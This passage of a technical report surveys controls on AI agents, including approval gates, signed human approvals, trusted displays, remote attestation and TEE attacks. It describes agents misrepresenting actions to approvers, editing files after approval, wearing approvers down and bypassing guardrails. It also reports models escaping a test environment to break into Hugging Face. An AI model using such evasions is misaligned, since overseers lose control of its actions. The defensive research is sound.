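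The workflow in Hossen's example runs Terraform with "-auto-approve", which creates a new plan and applies it without waiting for approval, so whatever is in the files at that moment takes effect. HashiCorp recommends manual review for production, and warns that if the configuration drifts after a review and Terraform then makes a new plan, it may apply changes that nobody has reviewed.

Saved plans have practical limits. They can contain passwords in plain text, so a company must protect them and keep them out of the repository. They do not record the values of environment variables. Terraform also cannot detect whether a plan is being applied with credentials for the same cloud account it was created with, so the gate should check the account separately. Applying one plan invalidates any others made from the same state, so HashiCorp suggests allowing only one outstanding plan at a time.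 An agent that proposes many infrastructure changes in parallel would have to have them planned and applied one at a time.

Where the tool keeps no such record, the repository can contain a manifest whose changes people review like any others. This review is essential because an agent that can edit the manifest freely can also leave a file out of it. Alternatively, a directory rule can extend the approval to everything in certain folders. Such a rule is easy to write, but the approval must sometimes be renewed after an irrelevant change, and the rule can miss necessary files. In two of Hossen's three multi-file tasks, one necessary file was outside the directories that held the rest, so the rule would have had to name it separately. The agent's own list is still useful for comparison, since a file that appears only there may be missing from the manifest or the rule.

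### Change between approval and use

Even a complete list of files is not enough if the gate checks one version of them and the run reads another. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. GitHub documents a common form, in which a workflow waits for a person to approve the deployment and then checks out a branch by name. An attacker can submit harmless code, wait for the approval and change the branch before the job fetches it. GitHub recommends checking out a commit by its digest instead, because a digest always identifies the same code.

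OpenClaw, a program that runs AI agents and asks for approval before certain commands, has had the same flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-32979* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities, records that an attacker could rewrite an approved script on the machine before OpenClaw ran it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-32979* (2026) adds that this happened when OpenClaw could not tie the approval to exactly one local file. Version 2026.3.11 fixed the flaw, and OpenClaw now refuses such commands unless it can make that link. The fix protects the script but not the other files it reads, so Hossen's attack would still apply to them.

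A short gap can remain even when the gate hashes every file just before the run. If the gate finishes at 12:00:00 and Terraform opens the files at 12:00:05, an agent with write access has five seconds to change one. Hossen's solution is to run the task from the contents the gate verified. The gate could copy the files to a place where the agent cannot write, compute the digest over the copy and run the deployment from there.

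After the gate approves an output, an administrator may also withdraw the agent's right to deploy, or the company may tighten its policy. The request identifiers and short expiry times at the hub reduce this risk but do not eliminate it. In *CONTINUITY* (2026), a design for linked security checks for agents, the component that carries out the action therefore looks up the current state itself. Koch lists what to check at that moment: the digests of the item and the policy, the approver's authority and any revocation, whether the action and resource are within scope, and whether somebody has already used the approval.

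The system must run the final check and mark the approval as used in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two copies of a request could arrive together and both pass before either one marked the approval as used. *CONTINUITY*'s prototype performs this step in the memory of one program, and the paper acknowledges that real cloud providers have their own rules for simultaneous requests and partial failures. Koch adds that if a deployment times out, the company may not know whether it took effect, so it should check the live system before approving another attempt.

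### Effects outside an approved command

An approval can also be incomplete even when no file changes, because a command may start work that its text does not mention. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Agent Approval Laundering* using Vite, a widely used tool for building websites. A coding agent asked permission to install the project's packages. The approval record correctly named the install command, but omitted a further script that the installation ran and a file that it wrote to the project. In another case, an approved call to a documentation tool also contacted a remote server.

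Zhang and colleagues sort effects into six classes: starting a process, writing a file, changing the environment, using the network, using a container, and calling a tool through the Model Context Protocol. They compared 111 approval records with what happened when the commands ran. In 40 cases, the record omitted at least one class of effect that occurred. Adding general knowledge about the command, such as the fact that installing packages writes files, reduced this to 17. Then reading the project's configuration files reduced it to 13, all in test set-ups that the researchers had built. In 11 runs on real public projects, the first step reduced the number of incomplete records from 10 to 2, and the second reduced it to none. Many of the 111 cases were purpose-built, so a company should not expect the same rate of incomplete records.

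They also prove a limit on any policy that sees only the record. Suppose two install commands have identical records, but one is harmless and the other runs an attacker's script that writes files. The company wants to permit the first and stop the second. If the policy permits this record with probability x, it handles the harmless command correctly with probability x and the malicious one with probability 1 − x. These cannot both equal 1. The gate must get more information, refuse both commands, or restrict what either can do.

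To supply that information, Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that predicts a command's effects from the project's configuration before anyone approves it. They finalized its predictions before testing them on 17 new workflows. On average, the program predicted 93 percent of the actual effects, compared with 77 percent for predictions based only on general knowledge of the command. Of the program's predictions, 94 percent were correct. Adding them to the approval records reduced the number of missing effects from 10 to 3.

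However, the accompanying policy triggered additional approval requests in 17 of 18 cases, and 9 of the 17 workflows that ran did nothing beyond what the simpler record had already disclosed. A policy that triggers a request almost every time does little to help the approver find the dangerous command. Zhang and colleagues suggest refining the policy by destination, credentials or severity, but have not tested this.

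The six classes are also coarse. Hossen's Terraform edit would not change them, because the deployment starts a process and uses the network both before and after the edit. The digest over the authority set detects that edit. The digest would miss a documentation server that starts returning malicious instructions, because the server is not in the repository. The effect record would at least show the approver that the tool uses the network, so a company that wants protection against both problems needs both records.

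### Dependencies of an agent's skills

Agents increasingly use skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts for a particular kind of task. A skill can call other skills, packages and online services, some of which load only when the agent needs them. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a skill that pays invoices using a second skill for bank transfers. A user authorises one payment to one vendor. The second skill then updates itself from version 2.1 to 2.2, and the new version changes the recipient. The main skill's folder and signature have not changed, so a check on the folder accepts the payment.

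In one design, a program called a resolver starts from the main skill and follows every dependency until it finds no more. This produces the skill's dependency closure, which includes instructions, files, packages, tools, AI models, services and the links between them. The resolver computes one digest over the whole closure. The user's permission specifies that digest and sets limits on the effect, such as the recipient and amount of a payment. Just before the payment, the system resolves everything again. If the digest has changed, the system refuses or asks for a new permission, and it can list what changed. The links matter because the same components can be safe in one arrangement and dangerous in another. For example, a skill that used to call a package through a restricted helper might begin to call it directly.

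Zhu and Wang wrote 40 test cases, 32 unsafe and 8 harmless, and ran them through the full design and several weaker versions. Three of the weaker versions correspond to mistakes already described:

| Version | Unsafe cases allowed |
|---|---|
| Checks only the main skill | 26 of 32 |
| Checks the full closure, but only when the skill loads | 20 of 32 |
| Checks the closure and the effect in advance, without repeating the check at the end | 8 of 32 |
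| Full design | 0 of 32 |

The full design also handled all 8 harmless cases correctly. The researchers wrote the cases and the program together, so the results confirm that each check works as intended but do not predict how the design would perform against real attackers. They have not published the program.

Zhu and Wang's design relies on finding every dependency, as Hossen's relies on finding every file. Zhu and Wang examined 549 public skills from Anthropic's and OpenAI's repositories. Of the 526 that came with additional files, only 21 named all of those files in their main instructions. Sixty-seven skills had links to files outside their own folder, and none of the 549 declared its dependencies in the header of its main file. The format does not require skills to list their files or dependencies, so these omissions are not defects, but they mean a resolver cannot rely on a skill's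 own description. Zhu and Wang's system refuses the action when it finds a dependency it cannot identify exactly.

Online services are the hardest dependency to identify because an address such as bank.example/payments can stay the same while the operator replaces the software behind it. If the operator provides signed evidence of which version is running, the digest can include it. Otherwise, the digest covers only the address and the published description of the service, so it stays the same when the software changes. Zhu and Wang therefore let a company require stronger evidence for riskier actions. For example, a company might accept an address alone for reading public documentation but require signed evidence of the running version for a payment.

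## Human approval as a signed statement

An approval can cover the right files and effects without coming from a person. In Salfeld-Nebgen's example, the code-review system signs a statement that two engineers approved the payment build, but the engineers sign nothing, so the hub relies on the review system to identify who clicked. An agent working in an engineer's logged-in browser could click "approve", and the review system would record it as the engineer's approval. If each engineer instead signs with a private key that the agent cannot use, the engineer becomes an attester and the hub can check the approval directly.

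A signed approval is evidence that the holder of a particular key agreed to particular bytes. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) argue in *Approve What, Exactly?* that such an approval protects something only if an attacker who controls the agent cannot produce it and it commits to exactly the action that runs. They audited ten programs that run agents and, from their reading of the interfaces, found none that produces an approval record an outsider could verify. The programs store approvals as unsigned flags, so a company investigating a bad deployment has to rely on the agent's own software for a record of who approved what.

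### From the agent's request to a single run

European rules for online payments already tie an approval to its content. The code that a payer enters must be linked to the amount and the payee on the screen, and changing either one invalidates the code. Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway called Agent Step-Up that applies the same idea to agents. It runs on a separate machine that the agent cannot control. A production deployment of the payment service would go through it as follows:

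1. The agent sends the gateway the exact call it wants to make, with an explanation if it likes. The gateway writes the call in a fixed format, computes its digest and applies the company's policy, which can allow the call, refuse it or require a person's approval.
2. If the call needs approval, the gateway stores it and gives the agent only an identifier.
3. An engineer opens the gateway's page on a phone. The page shows a card that the gateway has built from the stored call.
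4. The engineer confirms with a passkey, and the phone signs a challenge that includes the call's digest.
5. The agent returns with the identifier. The gateway marks the approval as used and runs the stored call. If the agent sends different details this time, nothing runs.

The challenge in the fourth step is

c = H(tag, h, id, n, g),

where H is SHA-256, the tag marks the message as an approval, h is the digest of the stored call, id identifies the request, n is a nonce, and g is the digest of any standing permission that the engineer grants at the same time.

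The card must give the approver enough information to decide. Teaching slides from UT Austin's *Authorization boundaries* warn that "'Approve deployment' is not enough" and list what a person should see: targets, values, timing, the identity of the content and any preconditions. For the payment service, that means the build, the servers, the deployment time and the version it replaces. An engineer can't judge a build from its 64-character digest, so the card should also name the source commit, which the gateway can look up in the build's provenance. Agent Step-Up lists every recipient or destination in the card's heading, makes hidden characters visible and keeps the agent's explanation in a closed box marked as untrusted.

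Limiting each approval to a single use is easy to get wrong. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes a prototype that blocked only 77.8 percent of attempts to replay an approval until it enforced this limit, after which it blocked them all. The prototype's first version had checked a digest of the agent's stated intent instead of the bytes about to run, so an agent could get approval for one action and carry out another.

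An approval can go out of date even before it is used. For example, a workflow may wait for approval and then check out a branch by name, when the branch may have changed since the approval. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this "stale consent", and *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) proposes tying each approval to the current state as well. Under that proposal, if a manager approves payment of an invoice and the company then blocks the vendor, the approval no longer permits the payment.

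The phone's contribution is less clear. Kodathala and colleagues also tested a trusted confirmation window on the agent's own computer, and it performed the same as the phone in 137 of 140 groups of trials. The other three differed because only the phone version offered standing permissions. However, none of the simulated attackers took over the computer's display. An agent with full control of an engineer's laptop could cover the window or click the button, which is the main reason to use a second device. The phone also produces a signature that outsiders can check, unlike a click.

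The phone's key needs protection from the moment it is registered, because an agent that could register the first passkey in an engineer's name could approve its own requests. Agent Step-Up therefore requires a one-time link that reaches the engineer through another channel.

### Why the agent cannot describe its own request

Many coding agents write the summary that their user approves. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, argues that this makes the summary worthless as evidence, because an attacker who controls the agent also writes the summary. Researchers have already shown that coding agents' approval prompts can misrepresent what is about to run. Weng calls the missing property Consent Integrity and gives it four conditions:

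- A trusted component outside the agent produces the display from the real action.
- The display includes the facts that matter for security, such as where data will go and what the action will destroy.
- The agent cannot draw on the display or answer the request.
- No other action can run under the approval.

Banks and hardware wallet makers have long used trusted displays for the same purpose. An agent's actions are harder to display than a payment's amount and payee, because a one-line command may start a script that does almost anything. Weng's prototype tries to work out a command's effects and marks the command as uninspectable when it cannot.

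The prototype gave no warning for 10.0 percent of the 1,330 ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs listed in a public catalogue. It marked 87.0 percent of 28,798 examples of normal use as uninspectable. Both figures depend on which programs the prototype trusts. Trusting more programs would reduce warnings about harmless commands but miss more abuses. Weng assumes a protected display and a way to stop agents from bypassing the check, but the prototype implements neither.

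Kodathala and colleagues measured what a faithful display is worth. They used 609 pairs of a user's task and a planted malicious task from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, and had the agent describe each malicious action as the task that the user wanted. The approvers were simple programs:

| What the approver sees | What the approver relies on | Malicious actions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
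| The agent's description | the description | 54% |
| A card built from the real action, plus the agent's explanation | the card | 3% |
| The same card and explanation | the explanation | 54% |
| The card alone | the card | 5% |

A truthful card therefore did not help an approver who relied on the agent's words. For a high-stakes release, it is safest to leave the agent's explanation off the card.

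Fifteen current language models also served as approvers. In one test, the agent emailed a report to the user's boss, as asked, but sent a hidden copy to an outsider. All 15 models approved the request when shown the agent's description and refused it when shown the card. The models caught 30 percent of all attacks from descriptions and 98 percent from cards. They also refused 16 percent of harmless requests shown on cards, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. Without those refusals, the figure would have been about 2 percent.

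*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in a web browser operated by an agent. The card takes the recipient, amount and destination from the form about to be submitted, and the browser checks the action again before sending it. Attacks succeeded 68 to 100 percent of the time without the card, depending on the model, and never with it. The test had only 24 scenarios, and a program again simulated the person.

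### The Bybit theft

Around 21 February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit using valid signatures from its authorised staff. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korean hackers.

Bybit kept the funds in a cold wallet, whose keys stay offline. According to NCC Group's *In depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack*, a transaction needed the approval of at least three signers. The signers used Safe{Wallet}, a web interface for wallets with several signers. The attackers had compromised the machine of a developer at Safe, the company behind the interface, and used it to insert malicious code into the web page. When Bybit's staff tried to make a routine transfer to another of the exchange's wallets, the page showed them that transfer, but the transaction they signed gave the attackers control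 of the cold wallet.

The attackers removed the malicious code from Safe's servers two minutes after the theft, according to *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025). Investigators at the security firm Sygnia recovered traces of it from saved browser files. DL News reports that a second firm, Verichains, independently reached the same conclusions, and CryptoSlate's *Bybit exploit tied to Safe developer machine vulnerability* reports that Safe's own account matches.

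Every signature in the Bybit theft would pass a check, because the right people used the right keys to sign the bytes that took effect. However, they had not seen what those bytes would do. The signers had separate hardware devices, but Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* cites an expert who says that they approved without checking the full details on those devices. A separate device protects the key, but it protects the decision only if it shows the real action in readable form and the signer reads it.

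Requiring three signers did not help either, because they all relied on the same web page. In He and Yu's terms, the structural cut was one, since a single compromised component could mislead every approver. The payment company would repeat the mistake if its two engineers approved a release from one dashboard that an attacker could alter. A safer design would have each engineer's device fetch the request and display it with its own software.

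Agent Step-Up has a similar weak point. A passkey signs the challenge without displaying it, so the engineer depends on the gateway's page to show the matching action. Kodathala and colleagues used a program that checks security protocols to determine what a valid signature proves if the page misrepresents the action. They found that it still proves that the engineer's phone signed that digest, but no longer that the engineer approved the action.

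### How carefully people review

A faithful display helps only if the approver reads it. The most direct evidence on whether people do comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most prompts are probably harmless, so this figure alone does not show carelessness. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

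Adding reviewers would help less than it might seem. If two engineers each caught 13.6 percent of dangerous requests independently, together they would catch

1 − (0.864)² ≈ 0.25,

or about a quarter, and engineers who share habits and deadlines would catch fewer.

Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace most of these prompts with an automated reviewer, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers also had no stake in the code, and engineers responsible for a live payment system may take more care. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which the reviewer missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that went beyond the agent's instructions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

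Code reviewers also become more lenient with agents over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of pull requests written by agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22 percent fewer comments on specific lines. Approval rates for pull requests by human authors fell in the same repositories over the same period, and the agents' pull requests did not get smaller. Approval rates and comment counts do not measure how many faults the reviewers missed, so the reviewers may have learned, correctly, that the agents' work was good.

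The evidence is thin for the most important decision here, because none of these studies tested people who sign production releases on a separate device. The study by Kodathala and colleagues had no human participants.

### When a human in the loop helps

A common way to address the risks of agents is to put a human in the loop. The available evidence supports this when approval requests are few and the person can understand and refuse them.

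The drop from 17 to 5 percent within a session is the best argument for keeping requests few. Anthropic's users also reject 39 percent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests, although plans lend themselves to changes more than single commands do. A company can let the agent work freely inside a sandbox, an isolated area where mistakes do little harm, and ask for a signature only before something leaves it. The remaining requests must cover the important actions, because human approval can't stop actions that the policy allows without asking.

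A manipulated agent can also wear an approver down with repeated requests. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, this always worked when the gateway set no limits. Allowing one pending request at a time and locking the agent out after three refusals cut the success rate to between 45 and 60 percent. Those figures depend on the researchers' assumptions about how often a person makes a mistake.

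Standing permissions reduce the number of requests but make a careless approval more dangerous. When Agent Step-Up included an option to allow similar actions in future, one type of attack succeeded against a careless simulated approver 70 percent of the time, up from 30 percent.

To be legible, an approval prompt has to show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that uninformative approval prompts, such as a bare request to run "python3 setup.py", contributed to 31 of them. Users had turned on automatic approval in 80 of the reports, including some of those 31. In some cases they did so to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

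A reviewer may need more than a clear description of one action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) deals with harmful goals split into permitted steps, like the three requests that leaked the payment company's customer details. A full log contains the evidence, but reviewers must piece it together themselves. The paper's design instead gives them a card showing what the pending action would complete, given the earlier ones. The engineer who receives the third request would learn from the card that it gives a contractor access to customer data.

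A request is refusable if the approver can say no without undue consequences and the refusal holds. Deadlines make it harder to say no, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver more than growing trust. One practitioner interviewed for that study refused several requests, but the agent carried on another way, and the practitioner could not tell whether it still respected the limit. A signed refusal of one exact call likewise doesn't cover a different call with the same effect, because that call has a different digest. The company therefore has to turn an important refusal into a rule about the effect, such as "no deployment to the payment servers today".

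Approvers also need an option besides approving or rejecting an action as written. Some agent frameworks let a person edit the action before approving it. The gateway then has to store the edited version and compute a new digest before anyone signs, or the signature will cover the agent's original request.

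## Proving what ran: trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs

An engineer who approves a release on the gateway's page assumes that the gateway is running the program the company installed. Anyone who relies on the deployment hub's decisions makes the same assumption about the hub, because a substitute program could keep signing with the hub's key. The payment company can inspect its own servers, but a bank that relies on the payment service cannot. The company has the same problem when a program it relies on runs on someone else's machine.

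Trusted hardware can sign a statement identifying the program it loaded. A cryptographic proof can show that an action satisfies a written policy, regardless of which machine produced the proof. Either can give a verifier evidence about a computation the verifier did not observe.

### Remote attestation step by step

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. Phones use TEEs to protect cryptographic keys, and cloud providers rent them out for work on confidential data. A TEE can also sign a statement of what it loaded, and a distant party can check that statement. This process is called remote attestation.

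Suppose the payment company runs its release check inside a TEE. Call the program *f*, the agent's request *x* and the resulting decision *r*. Under the procedure in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, attestation would go as follows:

1. The platform loads *f* and computes a measurement *m*, which is a digest of the program.
2. The program processes *x* and produces *r*. It can also use secret data that the verifier never sees.
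3. The program computes d = Hash(x, r), which ties the decision to the request.
4. The platform puts *m* and *d* into one document and signs it with a protected key. The certificates for that key lead back to the platform's owner, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Intel.
5. The verifier checks the signature and certificates, compares *m* with the measurement it expects for *f*, and recomputes *d* from the request and decision it received.

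The platform signs whatever value of *d* the program supplies, without checking that it is accurate. The verifier can rely on *d* only because *m* identifies *f*, and the published source of *f* shows that it computes *d* from the real request and decision. If *f* let the agent choose *d*, a genuine platform signature could cover a false record.

A careful verifier finds the expected measurement by building *f* from source and measuring the result, which requires a reproducible build. For a release, *x* should also contain the hub's request identifier to prevent replay.

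The measurement describes what the platform loaded, so it stays the same if an attacker later exploits a bug in *f*. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft from a US non-profit research organisation, therefore separates evidence into three layers: the platform and its firmware, the application as loaded, and the behaviour of the operating system's kernel and programs while they run. Evidence for the last layer is the least developed. The draft's announcement, *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, says that attestation at launch has become a foundation of confidential computing, while continuous attestation at run time "remains largely undefined".

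### Separating the check from the decision

The standard vocabulary for this process comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* divides the work among these roles:

- The attester produces evidence about itself. Here it is the machine running *f*.
- The verifier appraises the evidence and issues a result.
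- The relying party uses that result to make a decision.
- The endorser, usually the hardware maker, vouches for the attester's ability to produce evidence.
- The reference value provider supplies the measurements that the verifier should expect.

Salfeld-Nebgen's hub both checks statements and acts on them, so it is verifier and relying party. These roles are worth separating for hardware evidence, because each kind of chip has its own report format, certificates and firmware versions. The payment company could leave those details to a specialist verifier, whose key would then become another trust anchor.

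RATS describes two ways to connect the roles. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, gets back a signed result and shows it to relying parties. An agent could carry the result to the hub, but it might be out of date by then. In the background-check model, the hub receives the evidence and forwards it to the verifier. The hub then gets a current appraisal, but it cannot decide while the verifier is offline.

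Both models start from a component that nothing else on the machine can verify. The published standard, the IETF's *RATS Arch & Terms* (2023), calls this component a "root of trust". It often supplies the device's identity, and it collects, protects or signs measurements of the other components.

### Proof-of-Guardrail: evidence that a check ran

Proof-of-Guardrail, published in March 2026 by researchers at Sahara AI and the University of Southern California, addresses false advertising about guardrails, which are programs that screen an agent's inputs and outputs. A developer may claim that a guardrail protects everyone who uses an online agent, but users cannot see whether it runs, and the developer may have good reasons to keep the agent's instructions private.

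In this design, the measured program contains the public guardrail and a proxy through which the agent must make all its calls to a language model. The TEE measures this program before loading the private agent. A user can then confirm, without learning how the agent works, that a particular guardrail handled a response.

The researchers built the system for OpenClaw agents on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's form of TEE, with GPT-5.1 as the agents' model. They simulated three kinds of tampering and detected every case:

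- After a change to one line of the guardrail's code, the measurement failed to match in 10 of 10 trials.
- After a change to one byte of the attestation document, the signature failed in 100 of 100.
- After a change to the response, the digest *d* failed to match in 100 of 100.

Each attack corresponds to one of the verifier's three checks, so the results show that the checks work as designed, but not how well they resist an attacker who looks for a way around them.

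The researchers also compared running times inside and outside the TEE. They used one guardrail for unsafe content, Llama Guard 3, and one for factual errors, Loki:

| Task | Inside the TEE | Outside | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 547 ms | 421 ms | 30% |
| Response to the same messages | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38% |
| Loki check | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 28% |
| Response to the factual questions | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 25% |

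Producing an attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and checking one took about 5. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary server, mainly because the TEE has to hold the whole guardrail system in memory. A month of continuous use costs about $140 instead of $8, which is little for a payment company but may matter to a hobbyist.

The guardrail's accuracy limits the value of attestation more than the overhead does. On the test messages, Llama Guard had a recall of 0.54 for unsafe content, so 46 of every 100 unsafe cases would have gone through with a valid attestation. Its precision was 0.59, so about four in ten of its warnings concerned safe content. The researchers say nobody should advertise proof of guardrail as proof of safety.

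A dishonest developer can also exploit the design. The guardrail has to be public so that users can check its measurement, but this also lets the developer study it and look for wording that gets past it. The private agent isn't measured, so if it can run commands inside the TEE, it might bypass the guardrail. The researchers suggest allowing developers to load only text instructions at that stage, not executable code.

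In the experiments, Llama Guard ran outside the TEE. The measured program sent each message to OpenRouter, an online service that provides access to many models, and acted on the result. The measurement therefore covers the program but not Llama Guard. The program can confirm that it reached OpenRouter, but the user has to trust OpenRouter to run the model it advertises.

In a second version, the agent offers attestations in a chat, and *d* does not include *x*. In a demonstration, a user asked whether to invest $20,000 of savings in a newly launched crypto token. The agent advised against it and added a note that included "tee_verified: true". An unprotected agent could write the same line, so the user has to request the full document and check it. Even then, the document proves that the system produced this answer but doesn't prove which question it answered.

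### TRACE: a common record for attested agents

Attestation formats differ between chips and clouds, which is awkward for a company whose agents run on several of them. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open specification for a single signed record. OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing for AI, introduced it in June 2026. On 25 August the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced that it would provide neutral governance for TRACE. The announcement names AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute as OPAQUE's collaborators.

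The example record in PyPI's *TRACE v0.1* (2026) happens to describe an agent that processes payments. Each part leaves a reader with something to obtain or decide separately:

| Part of the record | Example | What the reader still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | the production payments processor | trust in whoever assigns these names |
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a digest of its weights | the correct digest from the model's provider |
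| Runtime | an AMD TEE and its measurement | the expected measurement |
| Policy | digest, version number, mode "enforce" | the text of the policy |
| Data class | confidential | trust in whoever classified the data |
| Tool transcript | a digest and a count of three calls | the transcript itself |
| Build provenance | builder, digest, SLSA level 2 | its own list of accepted builders |
| Appraisal | "affirming", with the verifier's address | the verifier's key and rules |
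| Registry entry | an address in a public registry | a way to check the registry |

The record also includes its time of issue and a public key. Of the values in the table, only the measurement comes directly from the hardware. Software supplies the others, so their accuracy depends on that software, just as *d* depends on *f*. The weights digest is especially hard to verify when the agent calls a model hosted by a provider, since the operator has no copy of the weights and must rely on the provider's claim.

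TRACE mostly reuses existing standards. Its roles come from RATS and its format from another IETF standard, the Entity Attestation Token (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). Version 0.1 supports Intel and AMD TEEs, as well as Nvidia's H100 graphics processor. It is a developer preview, and its maintainers warn that they may make incompatible changes before version 1.0.

The strongest claims about TRACE come from its vendor, OPAQUE, whose chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, says "we can control what they're allowed to do and prove what they actually did" (OPAQUE, 2026). The company's announcement cites the July incident in which OpenAI's models left a restricted test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By OPAQUE's account, the models found an unexpected path out. A transcript of tool calls made through an attested runtime would not include what an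 agent did by another route, so TRACE might have shown which controls were in force without recording the attack.

The claims in the project's documentation are more modest than Fulkerson's. Mboizi (2026), in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents*, reports that TRACE does not protect a TEE against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or memory traffic, and does not record the model's reasoning. A record also does not prove that the model's decisions were correct, safe or lawful.

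Evidence of adoption is also limited. The Linux Foundation counts nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but automated builds can download the same package many times, so this figure is a poor measure of the number of users. Both organisations initially said that the Coalition for Secure AI would host the technical work. Infosecurity Magazine corrected its report after learning that the organisations had removed every mention of the coalition from their statements.

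*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), an IETF draft from February, covers some of what TRACE omits. It defines a signed format for an agent's messages, tool calls and reasoning traces, which an attester can include in RATS evidence. A signature on a reasoning trace cannot show whether the trace reflects how the model reached its answer.

### Attacks on the hardware

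A verifier that accepts an attestation trusts the TEE to keep its signing key secret and its programs isolated. Researchers have repeatedly broken both protections. The timeline in Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp in 2023 as the first software-based attack to defeat the integrity protection of AMD's SEV-SNP, a widely used TEE. In February 2025, Google disclosed that AMD's signature check for microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor, relied on an insecure hash, which let an attacker load malicious microcode. Manufacturers can usually fix such flaws with an update. The verifier must then reject reports from machines with old firmware, which is one reason to check MITRE's platform layer as well as the program's measurement.

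Vulnerabilities to physical attacks are harder to fix. In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a device placed between a server's processor and its memory. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail, published in October, extended the method to DDR5, and so to current Intel and AMD server TEEs. Unmitigated Risk puts the cost of the TEE.fail equipment at about $1,000.

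TEE.fail exploits the deterministic memory encryption in these processors, which means the same data can produce the same encrypted text again. An attacker who watches the traffic for long enough can learn which encrypted values correspond to which contents. The researchers used this to recover private signing keys, including those that sign attestations. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack succeeded even with AMD's newest protection against such observation switched on.

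Someone who steals an attestation key can sign a report naming any program while running a different one on an unprotected machine. The signature, measurement and digest would all pass the verifier's checks. According to SecurityWeek, the attack also breaks attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors, because that attestation relies on the Intel and AMD TEEs as its trust anchor.

AMD and Intel don't regard this as a defect in their products. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announces no plans for mitigations, because SEV-SNP isn't meant to withstand physical attacks. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel keeps its earlier position on such attacks. The researchers recommend software countermeasures, which The Hacker News expects to be expensive. The publication found no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

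How much this matters to the payment company depends on who has physical access to the server. An agent cannot attach a device to a memory slot, so a TEE can still be a trust anchor external to the agent. The machine's owner and data centre staff can attach one. Proof-of-Guardrail is meant to restrain dishonest developers, and in the experiment the developer rented a machine from AWS and had no physical access to it. Users had to trust AWS instead, as the researchers acknowledge. A developer who ran a similar system on a server at home would be well placed to forge its attestations. The chip's signature does not show where the chip is, so a verifier needs that information from another source.

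### Turning a policy into equations

A succinct proof is a short piece of data that lets a verifier confirm a computation was correct without trusting the machine that ran it. Checking the proof usually takes much less computation than repeating the work. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, class both TEEs and succinct proofs as "trusted computers", because either can show that an output came from running a certain program on a certain input. A proof is zero-knowledge (ZK) if it reveals nothing about the secret data behind it. Allen and colleagues warn that people often call a proof "ZK" when it is merely short.

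Proving an entire run of a large AI model this way is still very expensive, and Proof-of-Guardrail describes TEEs as the efficient alternative. Proving that one proposed action satisfies a policy is a much smaller task. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes that agents attach such a proof to important actions. His method first translates the policy from logic into polynomials, with zero meaning "satisfied" and any positive number meaning "violated":

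| Condition | Polynomial | Equals zero when |
|---|---|---|
| a = b | (a − b)² | the two values are equal |
| P and Q | P + Q | both parts are zero |
| P or Q | P × Q | at least one part is zero |
| P holds for every item in a list | the sum of P over the list | every term is zero |

Suppose the payment company requires that the tests pass, that there are no critical vulnerabilities, and that the build has either two approvals or an emergency waiver. Let *p* be 1 if the tests pass, *v* the number of critical vulnerabilities, *a* the number of approvals, and *w* 1 if there is a waiver. The policy becomes

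(p − 1)² + v² + (a − 2)²(w − 1)² = 0.

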